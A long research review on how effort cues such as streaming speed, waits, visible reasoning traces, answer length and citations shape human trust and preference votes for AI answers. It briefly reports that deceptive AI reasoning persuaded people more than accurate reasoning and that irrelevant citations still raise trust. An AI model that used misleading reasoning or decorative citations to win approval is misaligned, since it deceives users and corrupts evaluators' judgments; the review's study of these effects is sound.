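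The two percentages are the win rates of the same texts in two separate sets of votes, against whatever other answer was on the screen, so they don't need to add up to 100%. A Taiwanese news report, *AI 聊天不只拚算力 模擬人類「打字停頓」滿意度翻倍* (林, 2026), incorrectly describes them as the shares of votes in which people preferred gradual and instant answers.

Voters could also attach labels to their choice. They were 21 points less likely to call a replay complete than a fresh answer, 13 points more likely to call it superficial and 8 points more likely to call it incorrect. The differences were almost the same when the texts were identical, so voters found more fault with the same text when it appeared all at once. But the labels were optional and chosen along with the vote, so someone who vaguely preferred the other answer may have picked "incorrect" as a reason without having found a mistake.

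The 25.8-point penalty covers only visitors who preferred one answer. If a tie counts as half a win, the penalty among all voters is 15.9 points, which is still large. Most visitors did not vote, and replays did not change how many voted.

Replays seem to be penalized partly because they contrast with the text streaming beside them. Visitors could give any answer a thumbs-up, and they did so for 5.6% of answers when both were fresh. The rate for replays was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower beside another replay, so the penalty roughly halved but did not disappear when neither answer was streaming.

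The lottery covered only prompts that the site had received more than once in a short time, such as a question about the capital of France or an exercise to summarize a set text. Many of these prompts were short, and the ten most common accounted for 62% of the answers in the lottery. The votes were less concentrated in a few prompts, and the penalty was still 24.3 points after excluding the prompt with the most votes.

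More than half of the decisive votes also concerned long answers, averaging over 1,500 characters. The penalty was 48 points for these and 19 points for answers averaging under 300 characters, but a direct test showed no reliable trend with length. The result therefore extends beyond one-line answers to trivial questions. It may not apply to unusual or demanding requests, or to people outside the site's audience, which is largely French-speaking and includes many students.

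### When a streaming answer takes longer

If people reward unfolding text because it shows effort, they might reward it more when it takes longer. Chen and colleagues tested this in another 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, in which both answers were fresh and a typical answer took 20 seconds from request to last word.

Slow answers are often long, or come from models that reason more before replying. The researchers therefore measured how much longer each answer took than usual for the same model and amount of text. This delay could still depend on the question, so they also used congestion, because a busy provider's answers slow down regardless of what users ask.

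They measured congestion by how slow a model had been for other visitors on the same day, and then used only the part of an answer's slowness that congestion predicted. This method, which economists call instrumental variables, isolates the effect of the wait if busy days don't bring different visitors or questions, and if congestion affects people only through the wait. The first condition seemed to hold, but the second is less certain because answers on congested days contained somewhat less reasoning text.

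Longer waits did not detectably help an answer win votes. According to the congestion estimate, doubling an answer's time changed its chance of winning a decisive vote by between −5.4 and +1.4 points. Any benefit is therefore probably small, but a moderate penalty is possible, and one version of the analysis did find that slower answers lost votes. The figures for doubling are also partly extrapolated, since a typical change in congestion lengthened answer times by only about 10%.

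But slower answers made visitors less likely to ask a follow-up question. Doubling the wait lowered the share who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Most of the drop came from very long waits. In the slowest 10% of conversations, where a typical visitor waited 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest 10%, after adjustments. The share hardly varied among the fastest 80% of conversations.

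Votes can fail to reflect the harm of slow answers because they only compare two answers. If both are slow, one still wins, but the visitor may leave without asking anything else.

Chen and colleagues found a similar downside to slow replies in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to be recorded. Across 4.4 million replies, users were 1 to 2 percentage points less likely to send another message when a reply took nearly three times as long, from a base of 39.2%. The estimate based on congestion came mainly from later replies and the older GPT-3.5 models, and it showed no reliable effect for GPT-4 and similar models. WildChat users didn't rate the answers, so these conversations can't show whether the wait changed their opinion of them. People may also stop because they have what they need, so fewer messages don't always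 mean less satisfaction.

### Effort or easier reading?

The compar:IA results look a lot like the labor illusion. Customers of Buell and Norton's travel site also valued the service more when they could see it working, and longer waits did not add to its value. But the travel site showed a list of airlines while it searched, whereas a streaming chatbot shows the answer itself. People read the text as it appears, so streaming could help for reasons unrelated to effort.

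A plausible explanation is that people read along when text arrives at a comfortable speed but may skim a block that appears all at once. Zhou and colleagues cite an older study in which people understood text on a computer terminal better at 30 characters a second than at 960. If the same thing happened on compar:IA, voters who called a replay incomplete may have been sincere, because they had taken in less of it. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and Gong in which people accepted AI answers more readily when they appeared word by word rather than line by line, because they felt more immersed.

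However, the replayed text stayed on the screen, so visitors could read it as slowly as they liked. Pacing should also make little difference to reading an answer of one or two sentences. The 19-point penalty for short answers may therefore reflect something besides reading, but this is weak evidence because the margin of error is about 20 points.

The evidence for effort is also indirect, because Chen and colleagues could not ask voters how hard they thought each model had worked. "Superficial" could be a complaint about effort, but someone who had only skimmed a text might also use the word.

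Visitors may also have guessed, correctly, that an instant answer was a stock reply. Chen and colleagues describe a similar reaction among customers who had just dealt with a chatbot that failed to understand them. When a human agent using AI then replied unusually fast, the customers took the speed as a sign that they were still talking to the chatbot. People can dislike a stock reply because they want an answer written for them, even if they don't believe more effort would have improved it. Some visitors may also have taken the instant text for a glitch, since it is unusual in a chatbot.

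The compar:IA results are strong evidence of inflation, because the same words did much better when they streamed, but not of the effort heuristic. Only a designed experiment could settle whether that heuristic is the cause, for instance by telling some readers that software sets the pace, as Chen and colleagues propose. The site's developers changed the server in October 2026 so that each answer streams at its own pace. Votes since then could show whether slower replays still lose, but not why, because a slower replay both looks like more work and is easier to follow.

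### How the findings fit together

The results look inconsistent only if every delay counts as the same thing. The researchers varied different parts of the wait.

| What varied | Range | What stayed the same | Effect on judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before the first word | 2, 9 or 20 seconds | Model and speed of the text | Answers seemed slightly more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds |
| Speed of the text | 160 to 6,000 words a minute | The text itself | Quality ratings were slightly higher at 600 |
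| Whether the text unfolded | Streamed or almost instant | Model and prompt, and in one comparison the text | Instant answers were 25.8 points less likely to win |
| Total time to the last word | About 9 to 39 seconds for the middle half of answers | Model, with an adjustment for length | No detectable effect on votes |

A longer pause can therefore make an answer seem more thoughtful, even though a longer total time doesn't win it more votes. Total time includes both the pause and the writing, so people might value the pause but lose patience with slow text. Chen and colleagues could measure only the net effect.

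The difference in size between the text-speed and replay results is harder to explain. At 6,000 words a minute, a 100-word passage appears in one second, which is close to instant. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that this lowered quality ratings by only 0.14 points compared with the best speed. Suppose two equally good answers compete, one at each speed, and people's impressions of them vary independently along a bell curve, with the same spread of 0.83 points as in that experiment. The faster answer's chance of winning would be

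Φ(−0.14 / (0.83 × √2)) = Φ(−0.12) = 45%

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The replay penalty implies about 24%, so the act of choosing between two answers can't by itself turn the small effect into the large one.

Several differences might account for the rest. Decisive votes leave out people who saw no difference. Visitors to compar:IA watched two answers side by side, which made the contrast obvious, and the answers were to their own prompts, while Zhou and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were writing. No published experiment seems to have tested which of these matters most.

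The pause result also seems to clash with the older findings on bare progress bars and StatCast's slow forecasts, since a pulsing cursor gives no more information than a progress bar. But people may expect a chatbot, unlike a formula, to use the time to think. A pause also most obviously suggests thoughtfulness, and Tan and colleagues found no reliable change in trust.

A pause before answering should not give either model an advantage on compar:IA, because the site shows neither answer until both models have begun. If the slower model takes ten seconds to start, visitors wait ten seconds for the first word of both answers.

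## Does visible reasoning make people accept wrong answers?

Many AI systems now show a reasoning trace while users wait for an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show the full text. Developers present traces as a way to see how a model reached its answer. But a long trace is also an effort cue, and it might persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

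Recent experiments suggest that visible reasoning raises people's trust in an AI system, but the evidence that it makes them accept more wrong answers is much weaker. It is also unclear whether people respond to the apparent effort or to the arguments in the text.

### Trust without better results

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Everyone had an AI chat window beside the problems and had to consult it at least once on each one. The researchers chose problems on which the AI got five right and five wrong, so anyone who copied all its answers would score 5 out of 10.

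One group saw only the AI's answers, and another saw each answer with a short summary of the reasoning. A third group saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

| What people saw | Problems solved | Problems they thought they had solved | Trust (1–5) | Interest and excitement (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 | 0.73 |
| Summary with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 | 1.31 |
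| Full trace, then the answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 | 1.32 |

The best comparison is between the summary and the answer alone, because OpenAI's GPT-5 answered the questions in both groups and was right just as often. The summary raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations and made the system more enjoyable to use, but it didn't help people solve more problems.

People who saw the full trace solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer, and didn't notice that they had done worse. This result is harder to interpret because this group differed in more than the trace. GPT-5 does not expose its full trace, so Fernandes and colleagues used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. Both models got five problems right, but they may have worded their answers differently or made different kinds of mistakes. This was also the only group that had to press a button to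 see the answer.

The scores do not show directly whether people accepted the AI's wrong answers, because people can also lose points by rejecting correct ones. The full-trace group scored closest to 5, as we would expect if its members copied the AI more often. In this group, 35% said the chatbot was their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group.

### Which answers do people accept?

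Palod and colleagues measured acceptance directly. They recruited high school graduates because they wanted people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the study's problems themselves. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a very hard entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. The AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

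The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the full reasoning trace from the model DeepSeek R1, and the third saw the answers with a summary of that trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued after the fact that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

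People accepted 57.3% of the answers when they saw only the answer and 64.5% when they also saw the reasoning trace. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and so increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

Their own figures do not support this conclusion about traces. The gap in the table is the difference between the first two columns, in percentage points.

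| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Showing the reasoning trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. A slightly different set of figures in the paper implies a small rise in acceptance of wrong answers, from about 53% to 55%.

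False trust was highest among people who saw no reasoning, at 47.3%, only slightly better than the 50% they would have got by accepting every answer. Palod and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest that people who see only the answer to a problem they can't solve have no way to judge it. That is plausible, but it implies that the trace gave people some useful information.

False trust can fall even if people accept just as many wrong answers. When half the answers are wrong, it equals

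wrong answers accepted / (wrong answers accepted + correct answers accepted)

where both rates are percentages. For the trace, this is 54.0 / (54.0 + 75.0), or 41.9%. Almost all of the improvement over the answer alone comes from accepting more correct answers. Someone who mainly wants to stop wrong answers getting through should therefore look at how many of them people accept, not at false trust.

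The one-sided explanation did worst on that measure. It raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, although it raised acceptance of correct answers by more.

These comparisons are all imprecise. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points, and probably more because each person made several judgments. Even the increase in acceptance of correct answers is borderline. The trace could have raised acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points without the experiment detecting it, so the study does not show that traces are harmless either.

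People called the reasoning trace helpful in 56.5% of cases. The paper's figures imply that they then accepted about 89% of the correct answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they called the trace unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of the correct answers and 22% of the wrong ones. This suggests that a trace people find helpful persuades them almost as well when the answer is wrong as when it is right. But people rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

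### Why the two experiments disagree

Full traces seemed to lower performance on the logic problems but help people judge the science answers. One possible reason is that many people could solve the logic problems themselves, so a trace may have replaced their own thinking. People who couldn't solve the science problems would have had less useful thinking for a trace to replace.

Palod and colleagues also asked people before each problem whether they could solve it, and the results fit this explanation. When people said they could not solve the problem, they judged 58.9% of the answers correctly with the trace and 46.7% without it. When they said they knew the solution immediately, they judged 63.6% correctly with the trace and 80.0% without it. Few participants could have known the solutions to such hard problems, so the second comparison probably rests on a small number of judgments.

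If this pattern is real, an expert rating an AI system who could have found the mistake alone might do better to check the answer before seeing the trace, but a rater with no way to check the answer might judge it better with the trace.

### Showing the case against an answer

A two-sided explanation gives people reasons both to believe an answer and to doubt it. For a physics problem, a reason to believe the answer might be that it follows from the conservation of energy, and a reason to doubt it might be that the calculation ignores friction. Palod and colleagues compare this to asking reviewers for reasons to accept a scientific paper and reasons to reject it.

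People who saw two-sided explanations accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any condition. The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong answers was just as large with the full trace, although Palod and colleagues call two-sided explanations the only condition that truly helped people tell the two apart. The summary also raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though by less.

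Adding the case against the answer to a one-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of correct answers by 6. Neither drop is statistically reliable, but together they suggest that the counterarguments may mainly make people more doubtful in general.

An earlier fact-checking experiment gives some support to that reading. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) also tested explanations that set out opposing arguments. People who saw them were less confident than people who saw retrieved evidence, whether their own judgment was right or wrong. This doubt is useful when an AI system is often wrong, as it was in the exam experiment, but if the system is nearly always right, it could lead people to reject more good answers than bad ones.

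### Do people notice bad reasoning?

A reasoning trace could protect people from wrong answers if they spotted its mistakes. They do so fairly well when the mistake is obvious.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people the answers to six easy factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answers were always correct, but half came with flawed reasoning. For Miami, the flawed version placed the city in California and then concluded that it was not on the West Coast.

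Flawed reasoning lowered average trust in the answer from 4.09 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, and the share of people who accepted the answer from 94% to 86%. So people don't give credit just because reasoning is present. But most adults know roughly where Miami is, and a reader who knows nothing about a subject would find it much harder to catch such a mistake. The experiment also cannot show whether reasoning leads people to accept wrong answers, because every answer was correct.

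Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, used a harder task. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a short text about a social situation, along with an AI verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable. Each verdict came with reasoning, which the researchers had often altered so that it left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

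About two-thirds of people noticed the contradictions and invented details, but only 39% noticed a missing step. Even 39% overstates how many people detected it, since 16% reported an error when there was none. When Park and colleagues asked AI models to find the same errors, the models also had the most trouble with missing steps.

People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report the errors (correlation −0.29). The correlation between trust and reporting an error was −0.45. Park and colleagues suggest that people check the reasoning less carefully when they like the conclusion. Finding an error could also make people agree less. The questionnaire asked about errors before agreement, so this effect probably explains some of the correlation with agreement.

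The planted errors reduced trust from 3.23 on a seven-point scale for sound reasoning to 2.86 for reasoning with a missing step and 2.22 for reasoning with an invented detail. People therefore react to bad reasoning, but most of them can overlook a missing step in a plausible argument.

The amount of structure in a reasoning trace affects both how much people like it and how well they can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people compare six ways of laying out the reasoning for the same problem. The most popular format, chosen by 26%, was a plan followed by the steps to carry it out. When this format contained a planted error, people identified the faulty step 57% of the time, and they reported errors in 19% of the versions that had none. With a plain list of steps, they identified the faulty step 95% of the time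 and reported errors in 8% of the error-free versions.

A trace that looks carefully planned may therefore appeal to people without making errors easier to find. However, each person checked just one trace in each format, so the false-alarm rates probably differ by only about three judgments. People also rated the plain list highest for how much they would rely on it, which suggests that they don't always trust the most elaborate display.

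Readers also seem to misunderstand how a model uses its own trace. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from traces for simple math problems to see whether the model would then write a different sentence later on. They asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences changed the later one when removed. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

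This is a demanding test, and people can check whether an argument is valid without knowing which sentences influenced the model. But anyone who treats a trace as a record of work can't easily tell which sentences, out of forty that look like effort, contributed to the answer.

### Effort, argument or confidence?

Visible reasoning, unlike the travel site's list of airlines, can give people reasons to believe the answer. It may also be pleasant to read or sound confident. Any of these could raise trust even if people paid no attention to how hard the system seemed to have worked.

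Several results suggest that the content of the reasoning matters more than the amount of work it shows. In the exam experiment, one-sided explanations raised acceptance about as much as full traces (to 66.0% and 64.5%, respectively). Another model wrote these explanations afterwards, so they argued for the answer without showing how DeepSeek R1 had reached it. Two-sided explanations presumably took at least as much work to write, but people who saw them accepted no more answers than people who saw none.

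The logic-problem experiment gives a similar result. Average trust in the system was almost the same after a full trace as after a summary, at 3.80 and 3.83, and people were about equally confident in the AI's answers. If people were rewarding visible work, they should have trusted the system more after the full trace. The different models and the extra button make this comparison less certain.

Fernandes and colleagues think ease of reading explains their results better. People who found the system more interesting and exciting also overestimated their scores more, and their trust in it added little to predicting this. The researchers suggest that smooth, coherent text gives people a feeling of understanding that they mistake for success. The link between enjoyment and overestimation is a correlation, so feeling successful may instead have made people enjoy the system more. The researchers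 also didn't ask participants how much effort they thought the AI had made.

Confident wording can change judgments even when the reasoning stays the same. Sun and colleagues ended some explanations with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt. People accepted 96% of the answers after a confident sentence and 84% after a hesitant one. In the experiment on moral verdicts, confident wording didn't raise trust, but it made people less likely to report an error. If half of readers would normally report an error, the estimated effect would reduce that share to about 38%.

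The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which nearly 600 people judged the accuracy of true and fake news headlines. Deceptive reasoning from an AI system could persuade them more than accurate reasoning did. Visible effort alone would not easily explain that difference unless the deceptive reasoning also looked like more work.

The evidence does not rule out an effect of effort, and some of the best signs of one come from *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 234 people asked a chatbot for advice about a habit and about a difficult feeling. In two of the three groups, a panel showed the chatbot's supposed thinking for five seconds before the advice appeared. One group read that the chatbot intended to give expert guidance based on reliable knowledge, and the other read that it intended to offer empathy and support. Neither version gave reasons for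 the advice.

People who saw the expert version rated the chatbot's understanding and trustworthiness at an average of 71.6 out of 100, versus 61.7 for people who saw no thinking. Some participants' comments sound like the effort heuristic. One person who had seen the empathetic version trusted that the chatbot "was taking its time to answer me seriously". Some people who saw no thinking felt the chatbot had made minimal effort.

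But the two thinking panels had different effects, although both stayed on screen for five seconds. The expert version raised the score for understanding and trust, while the empathetic version made the chatbot seem warmer and more responsive to feelings. Neither reliably changed how competent people thought the chatbot was. If people were responding only to a display of effort, the two panels should have had similar effects.

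The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the panel from that of the wait, because the group without a panel didn't get the extra five seconds. Tan and colleagues found that a pause alone can make an answer seem more thoughtful. GPT-4o also wrote new advice for each person. Cox and colleagues used the same instructions in every group, so the advice should have been similar on average, but it was not identical. They did not test whether people would follow bad advice.

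Sun and colleagues varied when the reasoning appeared. Some people saw it with the answer, some saw it after a delay that depended on its length, and others had to click to open it. Average trust was 3.92, 3.91 and 4.03 respectively, with no reliable differences. This counts slightly against an effort effect, since a delay might have made the reasoning look more laborious. But with about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 points.

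People may also take length as a sign of effort. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. But longer explanations also have more room for arguments and details, so the result doesn't show that perceived effort increased people's confidence.

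### How to test for effort alone

To isolate the effect of apparent effort, an experiment would have to show people that the system is reasoning without letting them read the reasoning. It could blur a long trace or show one in a language the participants don't know. Everyone would wait equally long and see the same answers, half of them wrong.

| What people see during a 20-second wait | What appears with the answer | Visible work | Readable argument |
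|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | Nothing else | No | No |
| Long blurred trace | Nothing else | Yes | No |
| Blank screen | Short explanation | No | Yes |
| Long blurred trace | Short explanation | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the first two groups would show how visible work affects people who have no argument to read, and comparing the last two would show whether it still matters when they have one. The researchers would also ask people how hard they thought the system had worked, to check that the blurred trace looked like effort.

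Researchers should measure acceptance of correct and wrong answers separately. If the blurred trace raised both by the same amount, that would be strong evidence of inflation, since an unreadable trace can't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. If the blurred trace had no effect but the short explanation did, the arguments or the ease of reading them would better explain the earlier results.

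The experiment would need to be large. If people accept 54% of wrong answers after a blank screen and 60% after a blurred trace, it would need roughly 1,060 judgments of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four wrong answers per person, each group would need at least 265 people, more than ten times as many as in the exam experiment.

A blurred or foreign-language trace might make people think the system was broken. A readable trace about a different problem could look even more like a fault. A more natural version would hide the trace behind a label stating how long the system had reasoned. Fernandes and colleagues note that ChatGPT already puts its traces in a menu that users can open. In the experiment, participants would have to be unable to open it.

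No published study seems to have run this test on AI reasoning. The closest precedent may be a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, which Fernandes and colleagues cite. It found that explanations with no useful information could still affect people's trust in a system. But people may take such an explanation for a real reason, and it doesn't need to look like much work, so the study doesn't show whether a long display of reasoning would increase trust through apparent effort alone.

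## Do longer answers and more citations win votes because they look like more work?

Length and citations are part of the answer itself, unlike waits and reasoning traces. A longer answer may contain more information, and a citation may let the reader check a claim, so people can have good reasons to prefer longer answers and more citations. But both can also make an answer look as if it took more work.

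In blind votes, longer answers usually win more often than shorter ones. Members of the public also tend to favor answers with more citations, even when the cited pages don't support the claims. Researchers who vote on scientific answers seem more selective. Most of this evidence is correlational. Two experiments show more directly that citations can inflate trust, but neither measured how hard people thought the AI had worked.

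### How to read a coefficient

To estimate the effect of length, analysts add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns votes into scores:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B + *b* × *z*))

Here *z* is how much longer answer A is than answer B, and *b* is the coefficient that best fits the votes. If the two models have equal scores and *b* is 0.3, an answer one unit longer wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or about 57% of the time. A coefficient of 0 would give 50%, and −0.3 would give 43%. Analysts can use the same method for citations or anything else they can count.

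A coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing its unit. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies this method to votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. It divides the difference in length between two answers by the sum of their lengths, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalizes the result but doesn't define that step. It probably divides by the standard deviation, which would make one unit a typical gap between two answers on that site. If so, one unit of length could mean many more words on one site than on another.

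A coefficient also depends on which other variables are in the formula. The coefficient for bulleted and numbered lists was 0.111 when LMSYS adjusted only for formatting, but fell to 0.031 when it also adjusted for length. Much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain more lists.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, which gives the longer of two otherwise equal answers a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS adjusted its rankings for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

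These adjustments can also remove differences that come from better answers. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through its reasoning, which may make it both longer and better. The formula accounts for each model's average quality, but not for the quality of individual answers.

### Citations in public votes

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, used the method to study AI systems that search the web. Over seven weeks, people from 136 countries asked questions on a section of Chatbot Arena, compared two anonymous answers and cast more than 12,000 votes. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209), and so did longer answers (0.334).

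Answers with more citations may have won some of those contests because they were better. Sonar Pro, a search model from Perplexity, won 63.9% of its contests when it retrieved a lot of web material and 57.6% when it retrieved a medium amount. The version that retrieved more also cited more sources, but it may have won more often because its answers were better.

Miroyan and colleagues tested whether the quality of citations mattered by having an AI model compare each cited claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no reliable effect. The researchers conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence people.

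That reading is plausible but uncertain, for two reasons. First, some of the "irrelevant" citations led to pages on a related topic or pages that supported a slightly different claim, which voters might still find useful. Second, answers with more citations of either kind also contain more claims, so they are probably longer. Miroyan and colleagues do not mention holding length fixed in this analysis, and LMSYS's result for lists shows how much difference doing so can make.

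Both effects also varied with the type of question. The number of citations mattered most when people asked for an analysis and had no reliable effect when they asked how to do something. Length mattered about half as much for simple factual questions as overall. This fits the idea that people want the extra information, because a simple question needs little of it. It also fits the effort heuristic, since people may give little credit for hard work on an easy task.

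### Researchers are more selective

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 20,000 votes on answers to scientific questions. The 102 researchers who took part in the first stage had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. For each question, two models received the same 30 passages from scientific papers and each wrote an answer with citations.

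The table gives the coefficients from both sites. The percentages show how often an answer would win if it were one unit ahead on that feature and otherwise equal.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |

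Researchers seem to reward citations that support the claim and penalize those that don't. But Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in the same category. If researchers mainly object to contradictions, they might be as tolerant of irrelevant citations as the public is.

The difference in length coefficients is also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues removed formatting from the answers, and both models worked from the same passages, so the answers may have varied less in length than those on Search Arena. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, each unit would then be fewer words on SciArena, and the coefficient could be smaller even if researchers liked length as much as Search Arena users did.

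The researchers' votes were consistent. When they judged the same answers again two or more weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time, and a second expert from a similar field agreed with them 82% of the time. In a smaller check on Search Arena, experts agreed with the public's choices 68% of the time, excluding ties. But length and citations could still have inflated the votes, because experts could share a bias toward them.

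The sites also handled search differently. On Search Arena, each system did its own searching, so a longer list of sources could reflect a more thorough search. On SciArena, both models received passages from one shared search, so an extra citation showed only that a model had used more of those passages. Voters who understood this had less reason to treat citations as a sign of effort on SciArena.

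### More sources, but fewer citations

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, along with 169 votes from the ResearchQA collection, in which PhD-level annotators compared answers to research questions. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is higher when an answer spreads its citations over more sources.

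Suppose one answer cites four papers once each and another cites the same four papers twice each. The second has twice as many citations but the same diversity. The effect of citation count in this analysis therefore comes mostly from citing the same sources again.

Hou and colleagues also adjusted for length and for how much of an answer's content the other answer lacked. For the SciArena votes, they accounted for which models wrote the answers and the type of question. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead on a feature grew by one standard deviation.

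| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Length | −1.2 (not reliable) | +21.4 |
| Content the other answer lacks | +4.2 | No reliable effect |
| Mismatches with the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |

In both sets of votes, people preferred fewer but more diverse citations. The preference for fewer seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found a small positive effect of citation count in votes from the same site, but they did not separate repeated citations from new sources. Answers with more citations usually also have more sources and more content, and people like both.

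A rough sum shows how the two results can fit together. If an answer is one standard deviation ahead on diversity, count, length and new content, its chance of winning changes by about

1.8 − 3.5 − 1.2 + 4.2 = +1.3 points

Zhao and colleagues' coefficient of 0.039 implies a gain of about 1 point. The close match is partly luck, because these features don't rise in step and the length estimate is unreliable. Still, the comparison shows that citation count can have a positive effect on its own and a negative one after adjustment.

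Mismatches are easier to find than irrelevant citations, which may explain the penalty for mismatches despite the public's tolerance of irrelevant citations. A mismatch means that a number in the text has no entry in the reference list, or that the text never cites an entry in the list. A reader can notice this without opening a source, but has to open the page and compare it with the claim to discover that a citation is irrelevant.

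### Adding citations to the same text

Experiments can test for inflation more directly by adding citations to a fixed text. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as vaccines and gun control to 4,927 people in the United States. Some people saw reference links with the answers and others did not. The links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, whether or not the links were valid.

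The result for invalid links is the most useful for measuring inflation, because broken or invented links don't help readers, so any extra trust they add is undeserved. Answers with working links may deserve higher trust, since readers can use the links to check a claim or learn more.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer was at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations that were relevant search results, while others saw citations picked at random from the sources for other participants' questions.

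People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. If people had treated each citation as a sign of extra work, five should have raised it more. However, each person saw the same number of citations throughout, so no one compared answers with one citation to answers with five. The number might matter more in a blind vote, where the answers appear side by side.

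Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. People could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Still, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. Someone who found an irrelevant source early may have trusted later answers less without checking them.

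When people checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. That difference could easily be due to chance, so checking may have removed the advantage of a random citation. But people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it, which could also explain the lower rating.

One flaw in the experiment is that answers with citations took slightly longer to appear, because the website had to search for sources. Other research has found that a pause can make an answer seem more thoughtful, so the delay may have contributed to the higher trust.

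### Why do longer answers win?

A longer answer could win votes because it contains more useful content. People who skim it might also assume that it is thorough. Or people might take its length as a sign that the system worked hard, and give it credit for that. The last two explanations are easy to confuse, but only the effort explanation depends on what people believe about how the system produced the answer, rather than about the answer itself.

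Much longer answers tend to win more votes than much shorter ones. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes votes by users of a chat application, answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Most of the remaining votes should be ties, so the longer answer won about 67 / (67 + 20), or 77%, of the decisive votes. Longer answers also tend to win on compar:IA.

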